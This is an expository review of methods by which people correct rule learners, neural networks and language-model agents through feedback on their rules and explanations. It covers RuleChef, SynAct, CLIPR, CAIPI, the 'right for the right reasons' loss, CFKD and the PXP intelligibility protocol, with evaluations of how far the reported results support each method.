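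A held-out test is less useful for rare cases. The quantity rule that mistook case numbers for quantities had perfect precision on the held-out test, but it matched only twice. RuleChef therefore discounts scores based on few matches, using the Wilson lower bound. At the usual 95% level, a rule that is right two times out of two gets about 0.34, while one that is right 95 times out of 100 gets about 0.89. The discount lowers the quantity rule's priority when it conflicts with another rule, but doesn't show what the rule gets wrong.

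### Three sentences of human feedback

Kovács and colleagues looked through the learned rules, picked three with visible problems and wrote one sentence of feedback on each. For the quantity rule, they told the language model never to match patterns like 1432/03. The repair took 92 seconds and two calls to the language model.

| Type of detail | Feedback? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
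| Quantities | yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | no | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | no | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The feedback on quantities clearly worked, although 35.6 is still a poor score. The gains for codes and people are little or no larger than the differences between runs could produce. The score for demographic details, such as nationality and profession, fell by 2.7 points, although nobody criticised those rules. This may also be chance, but it could equally be a side effect, because the language model can alter any rule during a repair. One run isn't enough to tell which. In a ripple-down tree, an exception for quantities would have left the rules for nationality unchanged.

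The people who gave the feedback had built the system and knew how its rules worked, so the experiment doesn't show what a lawyer or a court clerk would have noticed. Kovács and colleagues also don't report whether they had seen the test errors before choosing which rules to criticise. If they had, that choice would explain part of the improvement on the same test. The experiment does show that one sentence of feedback on a readable rule can fix a fault that the held-out passages had not exposed.

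### Written corrections for agents

Similar methods now correct language-model agents with short written instructions, without changing the agents' weights. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) describes a method that selects which of an agent's decisions an expert should review, then turns the expert's advice into a reusable rule.

SynAct has the agent attempt each training task eight times. It looks for situations that several attempts reached but handled differently, and measures how closely the choice is linked to the final result. Suppose four attempts at a database question search one table and four search another. If the two groups end with different queries, the decision scores one bit, the maximum for two choices. If all eight end with the same query, the choice made no difference and scores zero. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which result is correct, so SynAct can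 find important decisions even in tasks where every attempt failed.

The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions together and writes a "convention" of two to four lines on what to do, along with a description of the mistake it should prevent. The agent first attempts a new task without the convention. If it fails, a language model checks the attempt for the described mistake. The agent tries again with the convention in its instructions only if the model finds that mistake. This resembles a ripple-down exception, which also applies only under a stated condition. But a ripple-down program tests a recorded feature of the case, whereas SynAct relies on a language model's interpretation of what went wrong.

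The expert in these experiments was Claude Opus, a language model, not a person. Liu and colleagues argue that a human could do the same job, since it only involves reading a few decisions and writing a few lines, but they acknowledge they did not test this. Their results therefore concern advice from a stronger model to weaker ones.

After one round of advice, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points across 16 combinations of agent and task, though some of the gain may have come from giving the agents a second attempt at failed tasks. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the convention to the agent on every database task, 32 to 36 successes became failures. Giving it only after a failed attempt could not cause such losses, because an agent that succeeded at first never saw it. The benchmark shows which first attempts failed, but in ordinary use somebody would have to notice the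 failure.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which keeps a user's preferences as a numbered list of rules in plain English. CLIPR asks the user a few questions, writes the rules and uses them to choose among options, such as which drink to bring. If its choices become unusually poor, a component called the critic may ask the user another question and propose a revision. CLIPR accepts the revision only if it would have done at least as well as the current rules on the decisions made under them. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with both real people and simulated users.

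Plain-English rules let a user catch errors in how their requests were turned into rules. In one of the study's conversations, the user asked for no caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. A user who finishes lunch at one o'clock could see that the rule bans caffeine an hour too early, and object.

To test the acceptance step, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately false answers to the critic's questions. CLIPR accepted eight of the 33 revisions that followed. The researchers describe the resulting gain in accuracy as small. Only the answers were false, and the records of which choices had been right remained accurate. A mistaken expert who supplied both the answers and the records would be much harder to catch.

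In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR made the preferred choice in 84.0% of familiar situations, compared with 69.5% for a method that works directly from the conversation. The gap was only two points in unfamiliar situations. These scores don't separate the benefit of later corrections from that of the first conversation.

### Local repair or relearning

The biochemist can predict the effect of a ripple-down exception because it changes only the reports that reach it and satisfy its condition. However, she has to make repeated corrections, and the rule set keeps growing. Relearning the whole rule set could replace a dozen exceptions with one general rule, but it could also discard a correction she made months ago.

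For example, suppose the laboratory relearns its rules from 1,000 reports with high potassium. Three come from damaged samples and need no call, and the other 997 need one. A learner that prefers short rules and tolerates errors in up to 0.5% of cases will return to "call if potassium is high", which is wrong in only 0.3% of these cases but drops the biochemist's correction. She would have to enter the correction as a constraint to make sure the learner kept it.

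The acceptance tests in RuleChef and CLIPR reduce this risk without removing it. RuleChef finishes by dropping any rule whose removal doesn't lower the score on the held-out passages. It could therefore drop a rule that a person requested for a rare case, if no held-out passage contains that case. CLIPR compares revisions only on decisions made under the current rules, so a new revision could undo a correction from two revisions ago and still pass. Both systems could also require that every case a person has ever corrected still comes out right. Ripple-down rules build in this check by storing a case with each rule.

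The two approaches can also work together. Compton describes ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, which may be a machine-learned model. The model's answer is the default, and an expert adds an exception whenever that answer is wrong. Researchers have applied this to detecting duplicate invoices and, in 2023, to credit-risk models that had too few training examples of some kinds of borrower. The expert doesn't need to understand the model, so the method would work even with a neural network. But the wrapper corrects only the model's output, so the model will repeat the mistake in any case the exceptions don't cover.

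## Correcting neural networks through their explanations

An expert cannot correct a neural network by deleting a clause, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for "damaged sample". She can still object to an explanation, such as a heatmap of the pixels that most affected a prediction, and a program can turn her objection into further training. In this approach, called explanatory interactive learning, the program either adds new training cases or adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. So far, adding cases has changed networks' behaviour more reliably than adding penalties.

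Corrections usually target a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a pneumonia network that relied on the marks hospitals put on their X-rays. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the marks helped predict it. An ordinary test doesn't expose such a fault, because the test images usually contain the same shortcut.

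### Adding altered copies

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced, works with any kind of classifier. One round goes like this:

1. The program picks an informative case, often one the model is unsure about, then predicts its label and explains the prediction.
2. The expert checks both. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label and the explanation are both right, she does nothing.
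3. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the features that should not count.
4. The program copies the case several times, changes the marked features, keeps the label and adds the copies to the training data.
5. The model trains again.

Suppose a network correctly predicts a call for report A, and the explanation highlights the high potassium and the ward. The biochemist marks the ward as irrelevant. CAIPI then adds copies of A in which the patient is at a clinic or in the emergency department, all labelled "call". If she marks two features and CAIPI makes three copies for each, it adds six new cases. Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples, although the network may already be right about some of them.

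The accuracy of the copies depends on her judgement. If she wrongly marked "undamaged" as irrelevant, CAIPI would add a damaged sample labelled "call" and train the network to make the same mistake that report C exposed.

The explanations come from a separate program called LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME chooses the alterations at random, so its explanation of the same prediction can change from run to run. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the features that came up most often.

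They tested the altered copies on small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The annotator was simulated and always marked exactly the right pixels.

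In a second test, a simulated annotator tried to steer a classifier towards one of two rules that fitted the data equally well. This worked for a classifier designed to use few features but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many, so a correction also depends on whether the model can express what the expert wants. For inspecting disks and welding seams, *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings (2024)* extends CAIPI with near hits (cases just inside a category) and near misses (cases just outside it).

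### The "right for the right reasons" loss

A network trains by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term that grows when a prediction is sensitive to a feature the expert has ruled out:

```
loss =  Σn Σk  −y[n,k] · log p[n,k]                       (right answers)
      + λ1 · Σn Σd ( A[n,d] · ∂/∂x[n,d] Σk log p[n,k] )²   (right reasons)
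      + λ2 · Σi θ[i]²                                     (small weights)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n* counts the cases, *k* the possible answers, *d* the features and *i* the network's weights.
- *y*[n,k] is 1 if *k* is the right answer for case *n*, and 0 otherwise.
- *p*[n,k] is the probability the network gives to that answer.
- *x*[n,d] is the value of feature *d* in case *n*.
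- *A*[n,d] is the expert's mask. It is 1 if the feature should not matter in that case, and 0 otherwise.
- The derivative ∂/∂x measures how quickly the summed log-probabilities change as the feature changes.
- *θ*[i] is a weight, and λ1 and λ2 set how much the second and third terms count.

Take report A again, with two features: potassium (1 for high) and ward (1 for a ward patient). Let the network be as small as possible, so that it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and calls with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z). The biochemist rules out the ward, so the mask is 0 for potassium and 1 for ward. For a network like this, the derivative for the ward works out as the ward's weight times (1 − 2*p*). With λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.02, here are two networks that make the same prediction:

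| | Uses both features | Uses potassium only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (potassium, ward) | 1.2, 1.0 | 2.2, 0 |
| Probability of "call" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right answers | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Right reasons | 0.128 | 0 |
| Small weights | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| **Total loss** | **0.282** | **0.202** |

Without the "right reasons" term, the totals would be 0.154 and 0.202, and training would favour the network that uses the ward. The penalty reverses the order. But when *p* is exactly 0.5, 1 − 2*p* is zero, so the penalty disappears no matter how heavily the network weights the ward.

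The usual way to choose λ1 is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data probably contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ1 is much too large, training ignores the correct labels and the network does no better than guessing.

In their main image test, handwritten digits had grey patches like those in the clothing pictures. An uncorrected network got 99.6% of the training digits right but only 55% of the test digits. Masking the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, matching a network trained on clean digits. The researchers had added the patches themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the masks, and no expert took part.

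### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. They had 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel, and a camera recorded it on up to five consecutive days. Some images were hyperspectral, recording many wavelengths of light, including some invisible ones.

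A network reached 99% on the hyperspectral images, which seemed too good because only about half the infected discs had visible spots. Heatmaps showed that it identified infected discs mainly from the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, so the researchers masked it in every image and retrained the network with the penalty. They describe the interaction as simulated because the judgement came from a real expert, but she did not correct images one by one.

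To test the result, they replaced the background with a uniform one. The scores average the accuracy on healthy and infected discs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

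The third row is the best evidence that the correction worked, because only the original network fell to chance accuracy. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, perhaps partly because uniform backgrounds look unlike anything in its training data.

The correction failed on ordinary colour images. The researchers tried values of λ1 from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never completely stopped using the background. They suggest that the useful signs of disease lie mostly outside the visible range, which would have left this network with little else to use.

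### When the explanation improves more than the network

A penalty on a network's explanations is meant to change its behaviour too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether it does. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. In the test pictures, the shortcuts were random.

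They compared methods that change the training pictures with methods that penalise the explanation. The best of the first kind also trained the network on pictures with everything but the clothing masked out. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The penalties improved the explanations more, increasing the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points, so anyone choosing a method by its heatmaps would have chosen the less accurate one.

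The researchers tuned the strength of each method on the same test pictures they used to report its accuracy. This inflates every method's accuracy, so even 1.6 points may be an overestimate. They also made the masks automatically when they built the pictures. None of the methods worked well on the tint, because a mask can't separate the clothing from a colour that covers it.

In one setting, a combination of methods improved accuracy and the heatmaps, and made the model rely more on the clothing. But the heatmaps became worse at predicting which pixels would affect the model's output when the researchers altered them. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training had changed the explanation more than it had changed the model's behaviour.

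Suppose, for example, that a network treats the ward as a switch and counts any value above 0.5 as "on a ward". At 1, a slight change in the value has no effect, so the derivative and the penalty are both practically zero. But changing the value from 1 to 0 flips the switch and may reverse the decision. CAIPI's altered copies would expose this problem, because the network would get the clinic copies of report A wrong.

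Ross and colleagues describe derivatives as "necessarily faithful" to the network, which is true for small changes to a feature, but they acknowledge that a derivative can be zero far from the point where the decision changes. Other explanations can fail in other ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a heatmap can match a human's mask perfectly while the network relies on something outside the mask.

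The best reply to this objection is to test what the network does, as replacing the agar did. Dembinsky and colleagues also gave their networks pictures containing only the clothing or only the shortcut, and compared the scores. Such tests don't depend on any explanation being right, but somebody has to know which shortcut to remove.

### Another shortcut

Even if the penalty stops the network from using the ward, the network may use the time of day instead when wards send most of their samples in the morning. The intensive-care rules had the same problem when TURS replaced a count of platelet tests with a count of white-cell tests.

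Ross and colleagues demonstrated the effect with small coloured images that satisfied either both of two rules or neither. Their network always learned the rule about the corners. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the rule about the top row instead, even though the labels were the same. Masks marking the corners in 50 images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to cause the change if every training batch included some of those images. The correction has succeeded only if the top-row rule is the right one; otherwise, the expert has to notice the second shortcut and object again.

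They used this to generate alternative networks. The program trains a network, masks the features that network relied on most, trains another, and repeats. An expert can then compare several networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy without anyone pointing out the patches. By the last repetition, though, some networks were using the patches again, so the expert can't assume that later networks are better.

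### Judging altered images

Heatmaps can also hide errors that an expert would object to. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from toxicity testing, where a network classifies follicles in images of rat ovaries. The correct sign of a growing follicle is an extra layer of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger too. A network that used only size could still produce a heatmap centred on the follicle, and a biologist would have no reason to object.

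Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), shows the expert two images instead. An image generator alters a training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and the expert says whether the correct label has changed too. If the generator has only enlarged the follicle, the correct label is still the original one, so the program adds the altered image to the training data with that label and retrains the network. The expert needs to know about follicles but doesn't have to name the shortcut or draw a mask.

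CFKD scored best on four of the five tasks. For the first four tasks, the researchers used 1,000 images and a strong shortcut. Scores are averages over images with and without the shortcut in each class.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smiling faces | watermark | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Blond hair | sex | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
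| Cancer in tissue slides | hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Ovarian follicles | size | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The teacher in these experiments was usually another network. For the tasks with an artificial shortcut, the researchers trained the teacher on data without that shortcut. A laboratory that had such data could train its own network on them, so the results show what very good feedback could achieve. A human teacher took part only in the square task, with a weaker shortcut. The human's answers improved the student network, though less than the teacher network's answers did. Random answers reduced the student's accuracy to chance, so the extra images alone weren't responsible for the gain.

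CFKD also needs a good image generator, because the teacher can reject a feature only if the generator changes it. On the tissue slides, none of three older generators improved the network.

Delzer and Bender later compared CFKD with other methods under harder conditions. In most of their datasets, each rare group had only eight training images that broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. CFKD again improved networks most consistently. They also found that choosing settings was unreliable because the validation data had only two images from each rare group. Both researchers had worked on CFKD, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

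### Teaching the right reasons

Both the penalty and CAIPI start from what the expert rejects. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a network the right ones, because it can be wrong in more ways than anyone could list. The paper adds that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, making training slow down or end at a poor solution.

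In one proposed method, the expert marks the part of each image that justifies its label, such as a bird's beak when the beak is the only visible difference between two species. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the whole network learns from the labels as usual. In the other, the program passes the image through the network's early layers twice, once complete and once with everything except the marked part blacked out. It then adjusts an extra layer, placed just before the final decision, so that the complete image produces nearly the same internal values as the marked part alone.

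Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks of each kind on small sets of simple drawings, then tested them on new shapes that followed the same rule. The table gives average accuracy for training sets with equal numbers of each class, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training set | Test shapes | Labels only | Penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triangles, up or down | pentagons | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
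| 100 "foxes" and "cats" | triangles and circles | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 "foxes" and "cats" | triangles and circles | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

This supports their claim that the penalty can be worse than no correction. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. When they kept the extra layer but trained on both parts at once, the final accuracy on 50 foxes and cats was 74.9%, against 75.0% for the two-step version. There was a clear gap only with 500 drawings, where the accuracies were 79.6% and 87.4%.

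Dembinsky and colleagues' results complicate the argument, because one of their penalties encouraged the network to produce a heatmap that matched the clothing, a right reason, but did little for accuracy. Their best method showed the network only the clothing, much as Tao and Shokri show it only the marked part. Both successful methods change the network's input instead of grading its explanation.

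It also makes sense to have experts reject wrong reasons, because they often don't know the right ones. The plant biologist was sure that agar was irrelevant but could not have marked the signs of infection on a leaf with no visible spots. Tao and Shokri, who used fixed masks and no live experts, acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons.

Live corrections are rare in this research. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) is one study that used feedback from real specialists. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues had 713 people correct a classifier's explanations to see whether the order of the images affected them. The classifier was fictitious, so there was no network to improve.

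### Correcting a concept

A mask applies to the pixels of one image. If a hospital's mark appears in a different place on every X-ray, the expert needs a new mask for each X-ray she corrects. Telling the network to "ignore the hospital's mark" would be quicker, but that works only if something in the network corresponds to those words.

A concept bottleneck network provides this by estimating named concepts first and basing its answer only on them. Suppose such a network receives each laboratory report with a photograph of the sample, in which burst cells have turned the liquid pink. It scores three concepts from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight, and calls if the total is above 2:

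`total = 3 × high potassium − 4 × damaged sample + 1 × ward patient`

For report C, suppose the network misses the pink colour and scores "damaged sample" as 0. The total is 3, so it calls. The biochemist changes the score to 1, which lowers the total to −1 and cancels the call. This change corrects only report C.

She can also change the weight for "ward patient" to 0, which affects every report. Before the change, a ward patient with an undamaged sample and a borderline reading, scored 0.5 for high potassium, had a total of 2.5 and got a call. A clinic patient with the same reading had a total of 1.5 and did not get one. After the change, both have 1.5, so neither gets a call. With CAIPI, she might have to mark the ward on many separate reports to get the same result.

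The names can mislead her, however. During training, the network may have learned to score "high potassium" slightly higher for ward patients, in which case the ward would still affect the answer after she set its weight to 0. Dembinsky and colleagues note that, according to research on concept-based models, restricting what the user sees doesn't guarantee that the network uses only the intended evidence.

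Most networks have no named concepts, but a program can search their internal values for one. Delzer and Bender describe a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). For example, the program compares images with and without a watermark to find the direction in which the watermark shifts the internal values. One version removes the component along that direction from every image's internal values. If those values were (3, 4) and the watermark affected only the second, the simplest form of removal would leave (3, 0). Another version retrains the network, penalizing sensitivity to that direction.

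One direction covers every image, wherever the watermark appears. The retraining version was the method that beat CFKD on the tissue slides, although Bender and colleagues had given it labels showing which images contained the shortcut. Without such labels, someone has to sort the images first. The method also needs at least one class that has images both with and without the shortcut, whereas CFKD can create the missing images.

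### Networks that see and rules that decide

Another way to get named concepts is to have a network find things in an image and a rule learner make the decision. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, März and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to metal castings, using 7,348 photographs. A network outlines the flaws in each casting, and a program measures each flaw's size, roundness and distance from the centre and writes the results as logical facts. The rule learner, Aleph, uses these facts to learn rules for deciding whether a casting is defective or good enough to keep.

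The inspector sees the photograph, the outlined flaws, the decision and its reasons in plain English, and can reject the decision or any single reason. If she accepts "defective" but rejects a reason, the system creates an artificial casting with only the properties in the rejected rule, labels it "ok" and adds it to Aleph's data. Aleph then relearns the rules in less than ten seconds. The rejection applies to every casting the rule covered, without retraining the network.

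One invented casting may not be enough to remove the rule. Müller and colleagues set Aleph's `noise` to 10, so a single negative example would probably lower the rule's score by only one point, and a rule that explained 20 defective castings would probably survive. The inspector might have to reject the rule repeatedly or, better, use a constraint.

When the user rejects the reason for an "ok" label, her objection is harder to use. The system calls a casting "ok" when no defect rule applies, so the objection shows only that a rule is missing. Aleph needs more examples to find that rule.

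The first set of three rules was 98% accurate, but the researchers had labelled the 86 training castings "more-or-less arbitrarily", so the figure shows only that Aleph could reproduce those labels. They had not yet tested the system with inspectors.

Müller and colleagues first tried to locate the flaws with heatmaps from an ordinary classifier, but these were too unreliable, so they trained a network to outline flaws, using 86 hand-drawn masks. The inspector's feedback doesn't change this network. If the network misses a crack, Aleph receives no fact about it, and the inspector can't correct the omission by rejecting a rule. Müller and colleagues suggest adding an editor for the outlines, so that inspectors could draw in the missing crack and the network could retrain overnight.

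## Judging from the exchange whether each side understood the other

When an inspector rejects a system's reason for scrapping a casting, the system relearns its rules within seconds. This shows that her objection had an effect, but not whether the new rules reflect what she meant or whether she had understood the old ones. Baskar and colleagues propose judging both from a record of the exchange. In their protocol, PXP ("predict and explain"), each side compares the other's prediction and explanation with its own, then replies with one of four tags: RATIFY, REFUTE, REVISE or REJECT. The exchange is judged intelligible or not from the tags each side sent. These are easy to count, but a machine that simply defers to the expert scores as well as one that has learned something.

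### How each side chooses a reply

A session is normally about one case. One side opens it with a message tagged INIT, which contains the case, a prediction and an explanation. Later messages contain the same three items but have a different tag, and either side can end the session with TERM. Human and machine follow the same rules.

The choice of tag depends on whether the two predictions match and whether the two explanations agree:

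| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Predictions differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When there are two options, the receiver tries to learn from the message, then recomputes its own prediction and explanation. If both now agree with the sender's, it replies REVISE. Otherwise it replies REFUTE.

Report A comes from a ward patient with high potassium and an undamaged sample. The machine opens with "call, because potassium is high and the patient is on a ward". The biochemist would also call, but because potassium is high and the sample is undamaged. The machine's reason doesn't change her mind, so she sends REFUTE with her own explanation. The machine relearns, arrives at "high + undamaged" and sends REVISE. They now agree on everything, so she sends RATIFY.

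A system's designers have to decide what counts as agreement. For logic rules, Baskar and colleagues suggest that two clauses agree if each is at least as general as the other. The order of the conditions then makes no difference, but a missing condition does. For explanations in ordinary language, they expect that judging agreement may require training a separate model.

Report C, from the damaged sample, shows a weakness in this scheme. The machine outputs "call, because potassium is high", and the biochemist replies "no call, because the sample is damaged". They disagree on both the answer and the reason, so she has to send REJECT, and neither side tries to learn after a REJECT. The machine may still learn from the closing TERM message, but no tag would record that it had. The machine therefore responds less during the session to an expert who corrects both the answer and the reason than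 to one who disputes only the reason.

### When a session counts as intelligible

A session is one-way intelligible for the expert if the tags she sends include at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. The same test applies to the machine's tags. If both sides pass, the session is two-way intelligible.

Baskar and colleagues illustrate the definitions with some imaginary machines:

| Machine | Machine sends | Expert sends | Intelligible for |
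|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky, one exchange | INIT | REFUTE, TERM | neither |
| Lucky, continued | INIT, REVISE, REVISE | REFUTE, REFUTE, TERM | machine only |
| Obdurate | INIT, REFUTE | REFUTE, REFUTE, TERM | neither |
| Compliant | INIT, REVISE | REFUTE, RATIFY, TERM | both |

The lucky machine makes the right prediction by chance and explains it with gibberish. If it responds to each refutation with new gibberish, the session still counts as intelligible for the machine, because it keeps sending REVISE. The obdurate machine does not or cannot change its model. The compliant machine changes its model to fit the expert's view, and she accepts the result. The "helpful" machine gives an explanation that leads the expert to revise her own view, and that session is also two-way intelligible.

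A machine and an expert could refute each other forever if neither changed position. A version called PXP(k) prevents this by allowing each kind of repeated reply, such as answering one REFUTE with another, at most *k* times. Disputes over the prediction and disputes over the reason have separate limits. An exchange from INIT to TERM therefore has at most 3*k* + 5 messages, or eight if *k* is 1.

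The proof that sessions end applies only to "compatible" sides, which always give the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. A compatible receiver can't answer REVISE with REFUTE, because the sender of a REVISE has found that its new prediction and explanation agree with the receiver's, and the receiver must reach the same verdict.

The continued session with the lucky machine breaks this rule, because the machine judges that its new explanation agrees with the expert's and she judges that it doesn't. In many misunderstandings, one side likewise believes that they agree when they do not. But the definitions of intelligibility, like the proof, assume that the sides are compatible, and therefore that human and machine already share a standard for comparing explanations. Checking for that shared standard ought to be a large part of a test of understanding.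 Baskar and colleagues suggest that the two sides could establish this standard before the session starts.

Without a check such as the oracle, both sides could also agree on the same mistake. Baskar and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for when the oracle is involved. If the biochemist already knows the right decision from a fresh blood sample, and she and the machine then reach agreement, the machine must have the right decision too.

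### Past exchanges rewritten as tags

The clearest record comes from a study of chest X-rays for Covid-19, in which a radiologist assessed 30 of a system's predictions and explanations. Baskar and colleagues translated the radiologist's assessments into 17 RATIFY tags, 11 REFUTE tags and two REJECT tags. The system had no way to revise, so every session ended after one reply. By the definition of intelligibility, the 17 ratified explanations were intelligible for the radiologist, the other 13 were not, and no session was two-way intelligible.

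One of the refuted explanations shows why this result is odd. The system had decided that an X-ray did not show Covid-19, partly because it found a low probability of air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. The radiologist replied that the explanation left out clouding in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid-19. A radiologist who could identify this omission had almost certainly understood the explanation.

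Srinivasan and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the later paper, had reached the opposite conclusion from the same 30 assessments. They reasoned that a person who refutes an explanation must have found it intelligible, so they counted the 13 faulted explanations as intelligible and drew no conclusion about the 17 that the radiologist accepted. The later paper keeps this rule in a list of six signs of intelligibility, but its formal definition omits refutation.

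Translating the conversation into tags also involves judgement. The radiologist thought five predictions were wrong and faulted the explanation for each. The protocol's table assigns REJECT when both the prediction and the explanation differ, which would make at least five rejections. Baskar and colleagues used REJECT only when the radiologist thought both were wrong and offered no clarification, which left two. The 17 ratifications are the same either way, but two people could tag the same conversation differently.

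Logs from ACUITY, the interactive rule learner for network security, raise a similar problem. In each of two sessions, a security expert entered an example, objected to the rule that came back, and received another. Baskar and colleagues translate the objection as REFUTE and the new rule as REVISE. The expert then typed `none` to leave. That could mean RATIFY or REFUTE, since people leave whether or not they are satisfied. The sessions were two-way intelligible only if the expert was satisfied, which can't be determined from the log.

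The formal definition doesn't require the machine to be able to refute the human, so a machine that always revises and never argues can satisfy it. Moyle et al. had found that ACUITY lacked this ability to refute the human.

PEIRS, the pathologists' aid, passed every time a pathologist corrected it, because each correction translates into REFUTE, REVISE and RATIFY. But the program had to adopt whatever the pathologist entered, so its REVISE tags followed from its design. The final RATIFY was nearly automatic too, because the new exception contained the pathologist's own reason. These tags are good evidence that corrections got into the rule set, but much weaker evidence that either side understood the other.

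Neural networks that predicted better after being given chemical definitions also count as having sent REVISE. The chemists' knowledge was therefore intelligible to the networks, but only in the sense that it was useful.

### A test with a language model

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024, revised 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model proposed answers and an expert, or a stand-in for one, tested them. A scheduling program alternated between the two sides, and each wrote its tag, prediction and explanation to a shared database that the other could read.

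The two tasks, diagnosing chest X-rays and working out how to synthesise drugs, had 20 cases each. For the X-rays, a database stood in for the radiologist. Two chemists took part in the uncontrolled runs. Between 17 and 19 of every 20 sessions were two-way intelligible. With so few sessions, the difference between 17 and 19 could easily be due to chance.

These scores are high, but a simple program that replied to every refutation by repeating the expert's own answer and explanation might have matched them. The expert would presumably ratify the repeated answer and explanation, which would make the session two-way intelligible. The program would fail only when the first exchange ended in REJECT or the expert left early. A comparison with such a program would show how much of the score came from more than repetition.

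No session was "ultra-strong" for the human. Baskar and colleagues borrow this term from Michie's criteria for machine learning and define it using message tags. A system is strongly intelligible for a person if every session is one-way intelligible for that person. It is ultra-strong if the person also sends at least one REVISE. For a single session to qualify, the human must come to agree with the machine's prediction and explanation and never send REJECT. This is an easier standard than Michie's, because changing your mind about one case doesn't show that you now do better on others.

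The X-ray sessions could hardly have met even this standard, because the answers came from a database and could not change. The chemists could have changed their minds, so their result is more informative. But it has at least two explanations that would produce the same tags. The chemists may have had nothing to learn from the model, or they may have held on to a view they should have given up.

Once the researchers dropped the validation check, the machine could also revise without improving. A validation check, such as RuleChef's held-out test, tries a revision on other cases before accepting it. Without one, REVISE requires only that the machine now agree with the expert about the current case. A language model can do that by copying her explanation of report A into its next message, and it may then make the same mistake on the next report.

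Baskar and colleagues prove that a session that meets their definition also shows one of their six signs of intelligibility. For REVISE, the sign is better performance, but the proof assumes that revising one's view to agree with the other side improves performance. The validation check would have tested that assumption.

### What the tags leave out

Newer language models have since replaced the one in this test, but PXP has had little further testing. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols for communication between AI agents and cites only this one test for PXP. It says the protocol's tags are meant to determine whether the two sides truly understand each other's reasoning. It interprets REFUTE as meaning that the receiver understood the other side's reasoning but found it wrong or insufficient, and REVISE as meaning that the receiver found the reasoning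 intelligible and persuasive.

Baskar and colleagues don't count the REFUTE tag towards intelligibility because it doesn't show whether the agent understood what it refuted. In their example, an agent receives a mathematical proof, refutes it and ends the session. The agent may have found a bad step, or it may have been unable to follow the proof.

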